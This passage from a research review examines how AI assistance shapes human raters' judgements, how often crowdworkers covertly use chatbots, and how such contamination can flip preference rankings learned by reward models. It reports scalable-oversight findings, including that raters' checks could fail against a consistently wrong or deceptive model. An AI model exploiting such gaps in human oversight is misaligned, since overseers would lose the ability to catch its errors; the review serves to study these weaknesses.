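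Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points where the model's preferred answer was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong. The researchers call this over-reliance, but it would not count under the stricter measure in the fact-checking trial, because people did no worse than they had alone. The results do show that most of the benefit came from adopting the model's correct answers and little from catching errors. People also tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

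### When raters know less than the model

Fact-checkers can at least compare a sentence with a source, but raters who judge specialist work may understand so little of it that they have to rely mostly on the model's own explanations. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues examined this situation in *Confirmation bias*.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They could not use the web. The researchers told them that the chatbot was right most of the time, and chose the questions so that its original answers were right on exactly three out of four.

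Participants scored 55% before talking to the chatbot and 71% after. They could have expected to score 75% by asking for its answer and accepting it every time, so their efforts to judge the answers made the result slightly worse.

In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the chatbot's original one was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, combined facts from several replies to reach the answer, or did both. Looking for contradictions is a reasonable way to question a chatbot, but Recchia and colleagues point out that it would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

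Half the participants also read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They scored 73% overall and the others scored 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But those who read the arguments were clearly more accurate on questions where the chatbot's original answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated. The result also differs from that of the fact-checking trial, where opposing reports made no difference when the AI was wrong. This may be because participants here could ask follow-up questions about the arguments.

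This scepticism made the group that saw both arguments give less accurate probabilities overall, because the chatbot was usually right and the other group trusted it more. Help that makes raters warier is most useful when the AI is wrong, so a test made up mainly of questions the AI gets right may make that help look useless.

### Research that confirms a wrong answer

The second study gave people far more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they recorded a first impression, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, spent around 20 minutes researching online without chatbots, and then gave a final probability for each option. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

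Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. The quality of the list may be part of the reason, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would be useful to a non-expert. More surprisingly, a separate group of ten people who did their own research without an AI answer also scored 73%. Two of them beat all 106 freelancers in the main study. The group was too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. Still, there is no sign that the AI's answer was better than what people could find themselves.

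The freelancers' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer often contains many true statements. For example, an AI might explain a rule of evidence correctly but apply it to the wrong witness. A rater who looked up the rule would find the explanation accurate and become more confident in the conclusion, without having checked whether the rule applied to that witness.

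Research helped somewhat, because confidence in the AI's answer rose less when it was wrong than when it was right. But the second wave of freelancers still became more confident in wrong answers, even though they could earn $15 for every correct one. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to commit to a decision before seeing it. Participants in both of Recchia's studies had recorded their own estimate first, so that precaution is evidently not enough by itself.

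### An earlier success and its reanalysis

These results seem to contradict an influential study in which people with a chatbot beat both unassisted people and the chatbot alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the whole story, but the chatbot had the full text.

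| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result from the chatbot alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Majority of people with the chatbot, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |

Each figure in the experiment is based on only four people. Five people worked on each set, but the researchers excluded the best performer because that person did better alone than the chatbot did. That was reasonable for a study of people who know less than the model. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which helped them work out when to trust the chatbot. Raters whose work has no gold labels would not get that feedback.

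Even then, the help made participants overconfident. On the MMLU questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, somewhat above their accuracy of about 75%. When the group's combined confidence was 99%, the highest the scale allowed, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants had learned to question the chatbot well, for instance by requesting individual facts before asking for an answer. Recchia and colleagues obtained the conversations and found a pattern that fits a simpler explanation. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. The gap was wider in a second dataset from the same team, at 3.6 and 5.8 messages. If skilful questioning had produced the improvement, we might expect longer conversations to lead to right answers more often.

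The simpler explanation is that people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. For example, a person who knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the others will score about 55% alone. A chatbot might be right on 60% of all the questions, and also on 60% of those the person doesn't know. If the person answers what they know and copies the chatbot otherwise, they will score 40% plus 60% of the remaining 60%, or 76%. That is close to the real result, and it doesn't require the person to evaluate any arguments.

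The advantage depends on the person having knowledge that the chatbot lacks. Once the chatbot's knowledge also covers everything in the person's 40%, the combination scores no better than the chatbot alone. This may be why Recchia's own participants, who faced subjects they knew little about, fell short of the model.

The reanalysis is inconclusive. Difficult questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so long conversations may have helped even though they ended in mistakes more often. The QuALITY results show no relationship between conversation length and accuracy. Participants there may have truly cooperated with the chatbot, combining their better understanding of stories with its ability to search the text.

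### The pattern across many experiments

The results of individual trials depend heavily on the task and the model, so an average across many trials is useful. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. To make the experiments comparable, they expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary.

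On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a substantial effect. In the same experiments, they did worse by 0.23 standard deviations than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. As with CriticGPT, the assistance looks successful only when the comparison leaves out the AI working alone.

Two circumstances made a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One of the experiments in the analysis used the same design for several tasks and illustrates both outcomes:

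| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had no sound basis for overruling the AI. When they rejected its correct answers, they lost accuracy through under-reliance rather than over-reliance.

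The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations lost accuracy on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options. On creation tasks, the average result was positive but not clearly different from zero. Ordinary RLHF comparisons are decision tasks because raters choose the better of two answers, so AI help looks less promising for them. Writing a critique is closer to a creation task, and CriticGPT's benefit was clearest there.

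Most of these experiments predate modern chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 more recent papers on generative AI and found that the pattern hardly changed. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers made only small checks, so individual entries may contain errors. A more important weakness is that fewer than a tenth of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so most can show whether AI helps people but not whether people improve on the AI.

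The newer analysis also found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did. The two analyses disagree about explanations. The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, while the newer one found that explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. Even so, in the fact-checking trial, the reports with reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most damage when it was wrong, so their average effect depends on how often the AI is right.

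### Suggested labels for matters of opinion

Unlike the tasks in these trials, many rating tasks have no correct answers, so an assistant can change the data without making any particular label demonstrably wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment on such a task with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the work concerned 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and Covid vaccines. Annotators marked the themes in each excerpt, choosing from a list of 20 that included the influence of family and friends and mistrust of vaccines.

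One group worked without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text that identified AI as the source, or as highlighted options in the form. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

Without suggestions, human majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the presentation. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4's label 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the form highlighted it. Researchers normally treat such agreement as a sign of reliable data, but these annotators had all started from the same suggestion, as had the translation raters with pre-marked errors.

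The change was large enough to change a study's findings. Without assistance, raters marked data as a reason for people's vaccine decisions in four excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive. With GPT-4's text suggestions, they marked it in 19, and it tied for second most common.

Showing annotators a model's suggestions also raised the model's score when it was evaluated against their labels. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels that people chose or adds labels that they did not. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against unassisted annotators and 0.79 against annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers tested it against annotators who had seen Llama's labels. A developer that collected test data this way would greatly overestimate how closely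 its model matches human judgement.

It is harder to say that the assisted labels were worse. Annotators disagreed a lot without help, and people who have to consider 20 themes may overlook some that apply, so suggestions could remind them. Annotators who saw suggestions passed as many basic comprehension checks as the others and felt more confident, though they were no faster. But we can't tell from the labels whether GPT-4 reminded people of themes they would have endorsed had they thought of them, or whether its suggestions replaced their own judgment.

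Checking against a second model would not solve this. GPT-4 and Llama agreed more with each other (0.62) than either did with unassisted people, so a shift towards GPT-4's interpretation would also look like an improvement when checked against Llama.

Preference ratings have the same weakness. If an assistant recommends the warmer of two replies, a reward model trained on the rater's choice may learn to predict the assistant's preferences.

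### When help works

Raters first need to have something to contribute, which a developer can test by giving the same sample of items to people alone, to the AI alone, and to people with the AI. If the AI alone does much better on every kind of item, a better interface is unlikely to make raters improve the results, although a developer may still want human judgement as an independent check. If the AI is only better overall, people may still be better on an identifiable part of the work. For example, Xu and colleagues found that people were good at noticing manipulation in conversations, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats. But a developer needs to recognise the items people are better at in advance, and the AI's confidence helps with this only on some tasks.

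Help is also safer when it leaves the conclusion to the rater. If the AI supplies a quotation or a test case, raters can examine it and use it even if they reject the AI's conclusion. This works only if they are able to examine the evidence and it is relevant to the question. Recchia's freelancers may often have checked true statements that did not determine the answer.

Dividing the work between people and AI is promising but much less tested. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their results were positive on average but too few to be conclusive. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results, but other features of those experiments might explain this. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break questions into smaller ones and send people those it was unsure about. On their small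 sample of hard questions, human accuracy rose by 25 points for long stories, fell by almost 42 for advanced science and did not change for deception. In the deception cases, the model's smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. A division of labour can therefore fail before any person sees the task if the AI leaves out the question that matters.

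For matters of opinion, the safest approach is to collect the rater's view before showing any suggestion, ask again afterward, and keep both answers. The first answer is evidence of what people think, and comparing it with the second shows how far the assistant moved them. Where correct answers exist, a developer can include items that it knows the assistant gets wrong and compare assisted with unassisted raters on those. Human raters are supposed to catch these errors, but their performance on such items can collapse while their average over all items rises, as happened with the full fact-checking report.

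## How common is covert chatbot use, and why do raters do it?

There is no good estimate of how often raters at AI companies secretly ask a chatbot which of two answers is better. Researchers have mostly studied people who do small paid tasks, usually writing tasks, on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Their estimates range from almost nobody to more than four in five, depending on the website, the task and what counts as evidence.

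### The first measurement

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, reused a task from a 2019 study in which Mechanical Turk workers had summarised 16 abstracts of medical papers before ChatGPT existed. They offered workers a dollar to condense one of these abstracts into about 100 words, and received 46 usable summaries from 44 people. They chose the task partly because it is laborious for a person but easy for a chatbot, so workers were likely to use one.

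General-purpose detectors worked badly. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained a classifier for this task alone. For human writing, they used the original abstracts and 128 summaries from 2019, and for machine writing, 320 summaries that ChatGPT produced when given the workers' instructions. The classifier correctly labelled about 99% of the test summaries, and about 97% when the summaries came from abstracts it had not seen in training.

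The classifier estimates the probability that ChatGPT wrote each summary, so the result depends on the threshold the researchers choose. At a threshold of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) counted as ChatGPT's. At 98%, 15 did (33%). The published range of 33% to 46% comes from these two thresholds. The small sample adds further uncertainty, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

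The team also recorded what workers typed, copied and pasted. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but many had only copied phrases from the abstract. Another 13 pasted summaries shared little wording with the abstract, which suggests the text came from elsewhere, and at the stricter threshold the classifier labelled ten of these as ChatGPT's. It labelled none of the five summaries that workers had typed entirely themselves. These results support the classifier, although five summaries are a weak test for false alarms. The classifier was trained on unedited ChatGPT output, so it may also have missed workers who rewrote a reply or used another model.

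### Why later estimates disagree

*AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey of around 800 Prolific users. About a third said they had used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions, and fewer than one in ten said they did so very frequently. The researchers had promised participants that admitting this would not affect their access to future studies.

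That third is the share of people who have ever done it. The share of answers that come from a chatbot, the contamination rate, could be far smaller. If a third of participants used a chatbot for one answer in ten, only about 3% of all answers would be affected. A developer needs the contamination rate to judge how much of a dataset to distrust.

People may also hide their chatbot use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) compared what participants admitted with what they did in a survey about drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied survey questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted to using AI. One participant's pasted text still contained "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from the chatbot's page.

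| Group | Participants | Flagged as likely AI users | Admitted using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5-minute survey | 50 | 8% | 0% |
| Prolific, 10-minute survey | 50 | 2% | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5-minute survey | 49 | 84% | 39% |

On Prolific, nobody admitted using a chatbot, including the four people out of 50 whom the researchers flagged in the shorter survey. Four out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. The admission rate on Mechanical Turk may be too high, because Xu and Malkin suspect that some people there clicked answers at random, which would produce false admissions as well as bad data. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together. The 84% is good evidence that something was badly wrong with the data from Mechanical Turk, but weaker evidence about how often an ordinary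 worker there uses a chatbot. It also doesn't show that use has doubled since 2023, because the two studies used different tasks and methods.

Copying and pasting is also unreliable evidence of chatbot use. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) report that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Some answers plainly came from a chatbot, such as abstract summaries of all the preceding instructions. But people copy and paste for other reasons, and Xu and Malkin treat the 45% as an upper limit. In the main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked copying and pasting and added several checks against bots, and only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. Still, a few participants who had passed every check submitted identical nonsensical answers.

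Asking workers not to use a language model doesn't always stop them. Rilla and colleagues cite a later experiment by the EPFL group in which up to 24% of workers used one despite this request.

Researchers who hire crowdworkers often notice chatbot use, but their reports don't show how common it is. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs of language models in their data. A researcher who had seen a single suspicious answer in years of work would be included in the 44. The other 56 may have had clean data or simply not checked. Researchers worried about the problem were also more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey, which did not forbid it.

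### Writing an answer and choosing one

These estimates concern written answers, and there are two reasons not to apply them to preference ratings. The first is that a chatbot saves a different amount of work. A worker writing a summary can hand over nearly the whole job, but a rater choosing between two short replies might finish sooner by reading them than by pasting the prompt and both replies into a chatbot. If the replies are long programs or legal memos, asking the chatbot could save an hour. Covert use could therefore be rarer than in the EPFL study for some ratings and more common for others. Veselovsky and colleagues suspected that other writing tasks would be affected too, but they offered their findings only as a cautionary tale for other kinds of work.

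The second reason is that a choice leaves almost nothing to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that the usual detectors look for statistical differences in writing, and a click on one of two buttons contains no writing. They propose a method that compares raters' choices with each other and with a language model's. They tested it on existing sets of human labels with simulated cheating raters, so their results can show how well the method finds cheats, but not how many real raters cheat.

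Researchers cannot assume that someone who uses a chatbot for written answers also uses it for multiple-choice questions. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question to check that participants had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tested them, so nearly all the suspected chatbot users should have got it right if they had passed it to a chatbot. Only 67% did, compared with 91% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin think that some used a chatbot for the written answers and then clicked through the rest without paying attention. They could not confirm this, and 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, where careless answers are common anyway.

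Rating work at AI companies often combines writing with rating. Cox reported that contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily, for example, summarise what they think a ChatGPT user wants before they rate and critique the replies. A reviewer can check the summary and critique for a chatbot's style, but not the rating. If Xu and Malkin's explanation also holds for this work, some chatbot-written critiques accompany ratings that a person made carelessly, and others accompany ratings that the chatbot made. A company could not distinguish the two by counting suspicious critiques.

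### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

The best evidence from commercial chatbot training is an investigation Cox published in September 2026, based on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects. Two of the three said people had lost their work for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that, among thousands of contractors, "tons" had been caught. A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they said was their termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

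Internal rules bar reviewers from using even Grammarly or AI translation, and require them to catch other contractors who use AI. The document that sets out their duties also forbids AI detection tools as unreliable, so reviewers have to judge from their overall impression of a contractor's work. They are instructed not to explain to the contractor why they suspect AI.

Two of the contractors worked through Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI training. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects. It said, without giving figures, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

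These accounts establish that contractors on OpenAI projects have used AI against the rules and lost work over it, but they do not measure how common this is. According to one internal document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. A hundred dismissals would be less than 1% of a workforce that size, and "tons" could mean more or fewer than a hundred. A count of dismissals would also leave out people whom reviewers missed and include any whom they wrongly accused. Contractors who look for AI-written work all day may overestimate how much of it there is, because the examples their colleagues post for discussion are the suspicious ones.

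There are similar secondhand accounts from Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns. In a forum thread, the user Infrapink shared a news article in which a worker under the name Bob said he had used AI illicitly for training tasks at Outlier. The platform later promoted him to a role that included catching others who did the same. Another worker, Alice, said she felt no guilt about using ChatGPT for such tasks.

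### Pay, deadlines and the risk of dismissal

Veselovsky and colleagues argue that crowdworkers have a financial reason to use chatbots, because they can finish more tasks and earn more. A simple model shows what else matters. Suppose a rater earns $w$ dollars an hour and a chatbot would save $s$ hours on a task. The rater has a chance $p$ of being caught, and losing the project would cost them $V$ dollars in future earnings. On money alone, covert use pays if

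$$ws > pV$$

The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $435 a week. At that wage, a rater who saves 20 minutes by using a chatbot gains $5. If the chance of being caught is one in a hundred, using it makes financial sense only if losing the project would cost the rater less than $500, slightly more than a week's pay. Only raters who expect the project to end within about a week therefore have a financial reason to take the risk.

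Raters often can't fill the time they save with other paid work, although the model assumes they can. Two-thirds of the surveyed workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for such time.

Where tasks have a time limit, however, speed can determine whether workers are paid at all. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. At Outlier, workers who needed longer than the set time could abandon the task or continue at a lower rate, and on some projects they received nothing if they also ran out of overtime. One teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document after the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but could not find the other, and risked being paid nothing as the time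 ran out. The article does not suggest that this teacher used a chatbot, but such pressure could give a worker reason to use one.

An AI trainer writing for the New Zealand news site The Spinoff describes the same pressure. Some tasks required an image detailed enough to support several linked questions, and the timer ran while the trainer looked for one. Some colleagues began searching, unpaid, before they started the timer. Missing the deadline could cost hours of earnings, but rushing risked submitting work that counted as low quality.

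In the Communications Workers of America survey, more than half of the workers given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The exact share is uncertain because the union is campaigning for better conditions and people with complaints may have been more willing to respond. The survey was about working conditions, and it can't show that short deadlines lead to chatbot use.

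Pay alone does not explain the differences between groups. Xu and Malkin paid the same $15 an hour on both websites, yet flagged 8% of participants on one and 84% on the other. They also expected more people to use AI on a longer survey, but flagged fewer there. They did not find that chatbots saved time, either. Suspected users took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six, although the difference could be due to chance. Some people may use a chatbot to save effort, or because they wrongly expect to finish sooner.

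How a platform pays may also affect whether workers covertly use chatbots. According to Australia's ADM+S Centre, US crowdsourcing platforms pay workers when they submit a task, while Chinese ones often pay only after checking that the work meets their standards. Payment after checking gives workers more reason to be careful, but also to submit whatever they think the checker wants, which may be a chatbot's polished answer.

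### Reasons other than money

Many participants in the survey Zulkey describes said they used AI when the instructions were unclear. Raters may often have this problem, since 87% of the workers in the union's survey said they were regularly assigned tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A chatbot can explain a confusing guideline in seconds, while a supervisor may not answer at all. The rules on chatbots can also be unclear. Bob, the former Outlier worker, said managers there wavered between lightly tolerating AI and banning it outright.

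In Zulkey's account, the most common reason was needing help expressing one's thoughts. Rilla and colleagues add that some participants use language models innocently, to translate instructions or write more fluently. Many researchers would accept this. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked when crowdworkers might legitimately use a language model, 22 of the 120 who answered mentioned editing or grammar, six mentioned support for people such as non-native speakers, and only 14 said it was never acceptable. The rules for reviewers on OpenAI projects make no such exception, so a reviewer whose second language is English has to choose between submitting clumsier comments and breaking the rules.

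Many raters also have little reason to care about a project. None of the workers AlgorithmWatch interviewed saw the job as a career. Outlier hides its clients behind code names, so most workers don't know whose model they are training, and it forbids them to discuss their guesses. Projects can end without warning. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler recalls in Longreads that AI training companies hired and dismissed her on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026), an article for the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia, covers a report that accuses Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work and then underpaying them. Outlier says it offers a flexible way to earn additional income, and some of AlgorithmWatch's interviewees valued choosing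 their own hours.

The dismissed contractor who spoke to Cox described a similar detachment. "I'm not a bad person or worker," the contractor said, explaining that they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work or sense of contributing to society. Detachment can also lead raters to spoil ratings without using a chatbot. Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

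Most people in the Prolific survey said they never used AI for open-ended questions, even though they worked for similarly small payments. They tended to say that their answers should be authentic and the research valid, and many considered using AI cheating. As participants in academic studies, they usually know that a researcher wants their own opinion. A rater who compares chatbot replies for an unnamed client may never have heard why a human answer matters.

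## What does covert use do to the labels and to the models trained on them?

Covert use can make a label more accurate, as it did when Carla's chatbot picked the safer program. On many tasks with a correct answer, chatbots do at least as well as the workers who might secretly use them. Preference ratings are more vulnerable because a chatbot's choice counts as evidence of what a person likes.

### Chatbots against paid workers

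The best argument that covert use does little harm comes from *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, early 2023). The researchers gave ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions for sorting tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by the writer's position on a US internet law. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. Two workers gave the same label 56% of the time, while two runs of ChatGPT on its default setting agreed 91% of the time. If the workers had secretly used ChatGPT, their labels would probably have been better.

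"Accurate" here means agreeing with research assistants the team had trained, on texts where two assistants had already agreed, which excludes the most debatable texts. *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023) avoids this problem by using a question with an independent answer, the political affiliation of the person who wrote a tweet. GPT-4 was more accurate than both the experts and the crowd workers.

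Better management of the workers narrows the gap. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, hired 415 Mechanical Turk workers, removed those who did badly, and collected 20 labels for each of 3,177 segments of scientific abstracts. The labels recorded whether a segment gave background, a method, a finding and so on. The best combination of the workers' labels was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4. Adding GPT-4's labels to the workers' raised accuracy to 87.5%, because the workers were better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at the other categories. The researchers could have lost that gain if workers had covertly copied their answers from GPT-4, because the workers' labels would then have repeated GPT-4's mistakes instead of correcting them.

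Recent models can match more careful human readers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled texts from 14 political-science studies themselves and gave the same instructions to 13 language models. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the researchers' agreement with each other averaged only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The 165 crowdworkers who labelled a selection of the texts agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

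The human standard was low by design, because the three researchers did not practise or discuss difficult cases. They also used GPT-5.5 to help write the instructions, which could have favoured the models, but the main findings held for three studies with original instructions.

The models' advantage does not extend to every task. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), the best model's agreement with people was 0.794, while people's agreement with each other was 0.872. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), which studies evaluative language, recommends checking for each new task whether a model beats trained non-experts. The argument that covert use is harmless is therefore strongest when the task is to sort texts by clear rules and the alternative is an untrained worker, and weaker when a company has hired a specialist to catch its model's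 errors.

### When the label is an opinion

If a developer wants Carla's own preference, she can't justify covert chatbot use by saying that the chatbot's labels are accurate. Zhang and colleagues make this point about preference and toxicity ratings, even though they accept that AI labels are sometimes more accurate than human ones.

A chatbot may still be good at estimating what people think on average. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked language models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. They compared the estimates with ratings from at least 50 members of each group. For women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. One person's yes or no is a poor guide to a group's average, so even a somewhat biased estimate can be closer. The researchers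 still consider human raters indispensable for very specific or rarely represented groups.

This finding does little to justify covert use, because Carla asks her chatbot which answer is better, not what percentage of people would prefer it, and she can submit only one choice. If the chatbot always names the answer that most people prefer, its labels will show 100% support for an answer that only 60% of people prefer, and the views of the other 40% will be lost.

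### How a minority of labels can reverse a ranking

Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer answer A, $m$ the share of the time that the chatbot picks A, and $c$ the contamination rate. The share of labels that favour A is then

$$q = (1-c)\,p + c\,m$$

Suppose A is a short, direct reply and B is a long one with headings. If 60% of people prefer A, the chatbot picks A 20% of the time, and 30% of the labels come from the chatbot, then

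$$q = 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48$$

The data now show a narrow majority for B, although seven labels in ten are honest and most honest raters chose A. The ranking flips when $q$ falls below one half, which happens once $c$ exceeds

$$c^* = \frac{p - 0.5}{p - m} = \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.25$$

Reward models turn this majority into scores with the logistic formula shown earlier, which researchers call the Bradley-Terry model. Solving it for the difference between the two answers' scores gives

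$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The best-fitting difference is 0.41 in favour of A with honest labels but 0.08 in favour of B with contaminated ones, so training on the contaminated labels will push the language model towards long replies with headings. Developers often collect only one label per pair, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs, so the formula also applies to kinds of answers.

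The result depends on what replaces the honest labels. The following table keeps $p$ at 60% and replaces 30% of the labels.

| Source of the replaced labels | Labels favouring A | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| None replaced | 60% | 0.41 for A |
| Random clicks | 57% | 0.28 for A |
| Chatbot that picks A 20% of the time | 48% | 0.08 for B |
| Chatbot that always picks A | 72% | 0.94 for A |

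Random clicks weaken the majority but cannot reverse it on average, however many there are, whereas a chatbot can because its choices lean in a consistent direction. In the last row, the ranking is correct but the difference in score has more than doubled, so training a model on it would do less to encourage the kind of answer that 40% of people prefer.

Ordinary checks may not reveal the loss of minority views. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, a model that followed the larger group usually passed. The paper recommends separate versions of the test for researchers who want a model to represent each group.

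The formula assumes that chatbot users would otherwise have given honest labels. If Carla would have clicked at random, her chatbot's labels replaced noise and may have improved the data. Contamination may also be uneven. A project with 10% contamination overall could have 30% on long legal memos, where a chatbot saves the most work, and the ranking could be reversed only on those memos.

### How much people and AI judges disagree

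A chatbot could realistically disagree with most people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared short stories by two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which had extra training in reasoning. The students preferred R1's story 42.9% of the time, while a set of language models that scored the stories favoured R1 in 95% of pairs.

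With these figures in the formula, about 14% contamination would turn a majority for V3 into a majority for R1. However, the uncertainty range for the students' 42.9% is 27% to 58%, so they may have had no real preference between the two models. The AI judge also scored qualities such as empathy and authenticity separately, so a rater who asked a chatbot which story was better might get a different answer.

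*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides larger and more practical evidence. Users of this website submit a question and a dataset, then vote between two anonymous AI-written analyses. Three AI judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, each agreed with the user's vote in 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons. Each comparison had only one human vote, so we do not know how often a second person would have agreed with the user.

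But the differences were partly systematic. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the AI judges. The judges favoured analyses that had used more software tools more often than users did. Sun and colleagues also used the Bradley-Terry formula to rank 12 models, once from users' votes and once from each judge's. The judges' rankings correlated only loosely with the users', at between 0.46 and 0.64.

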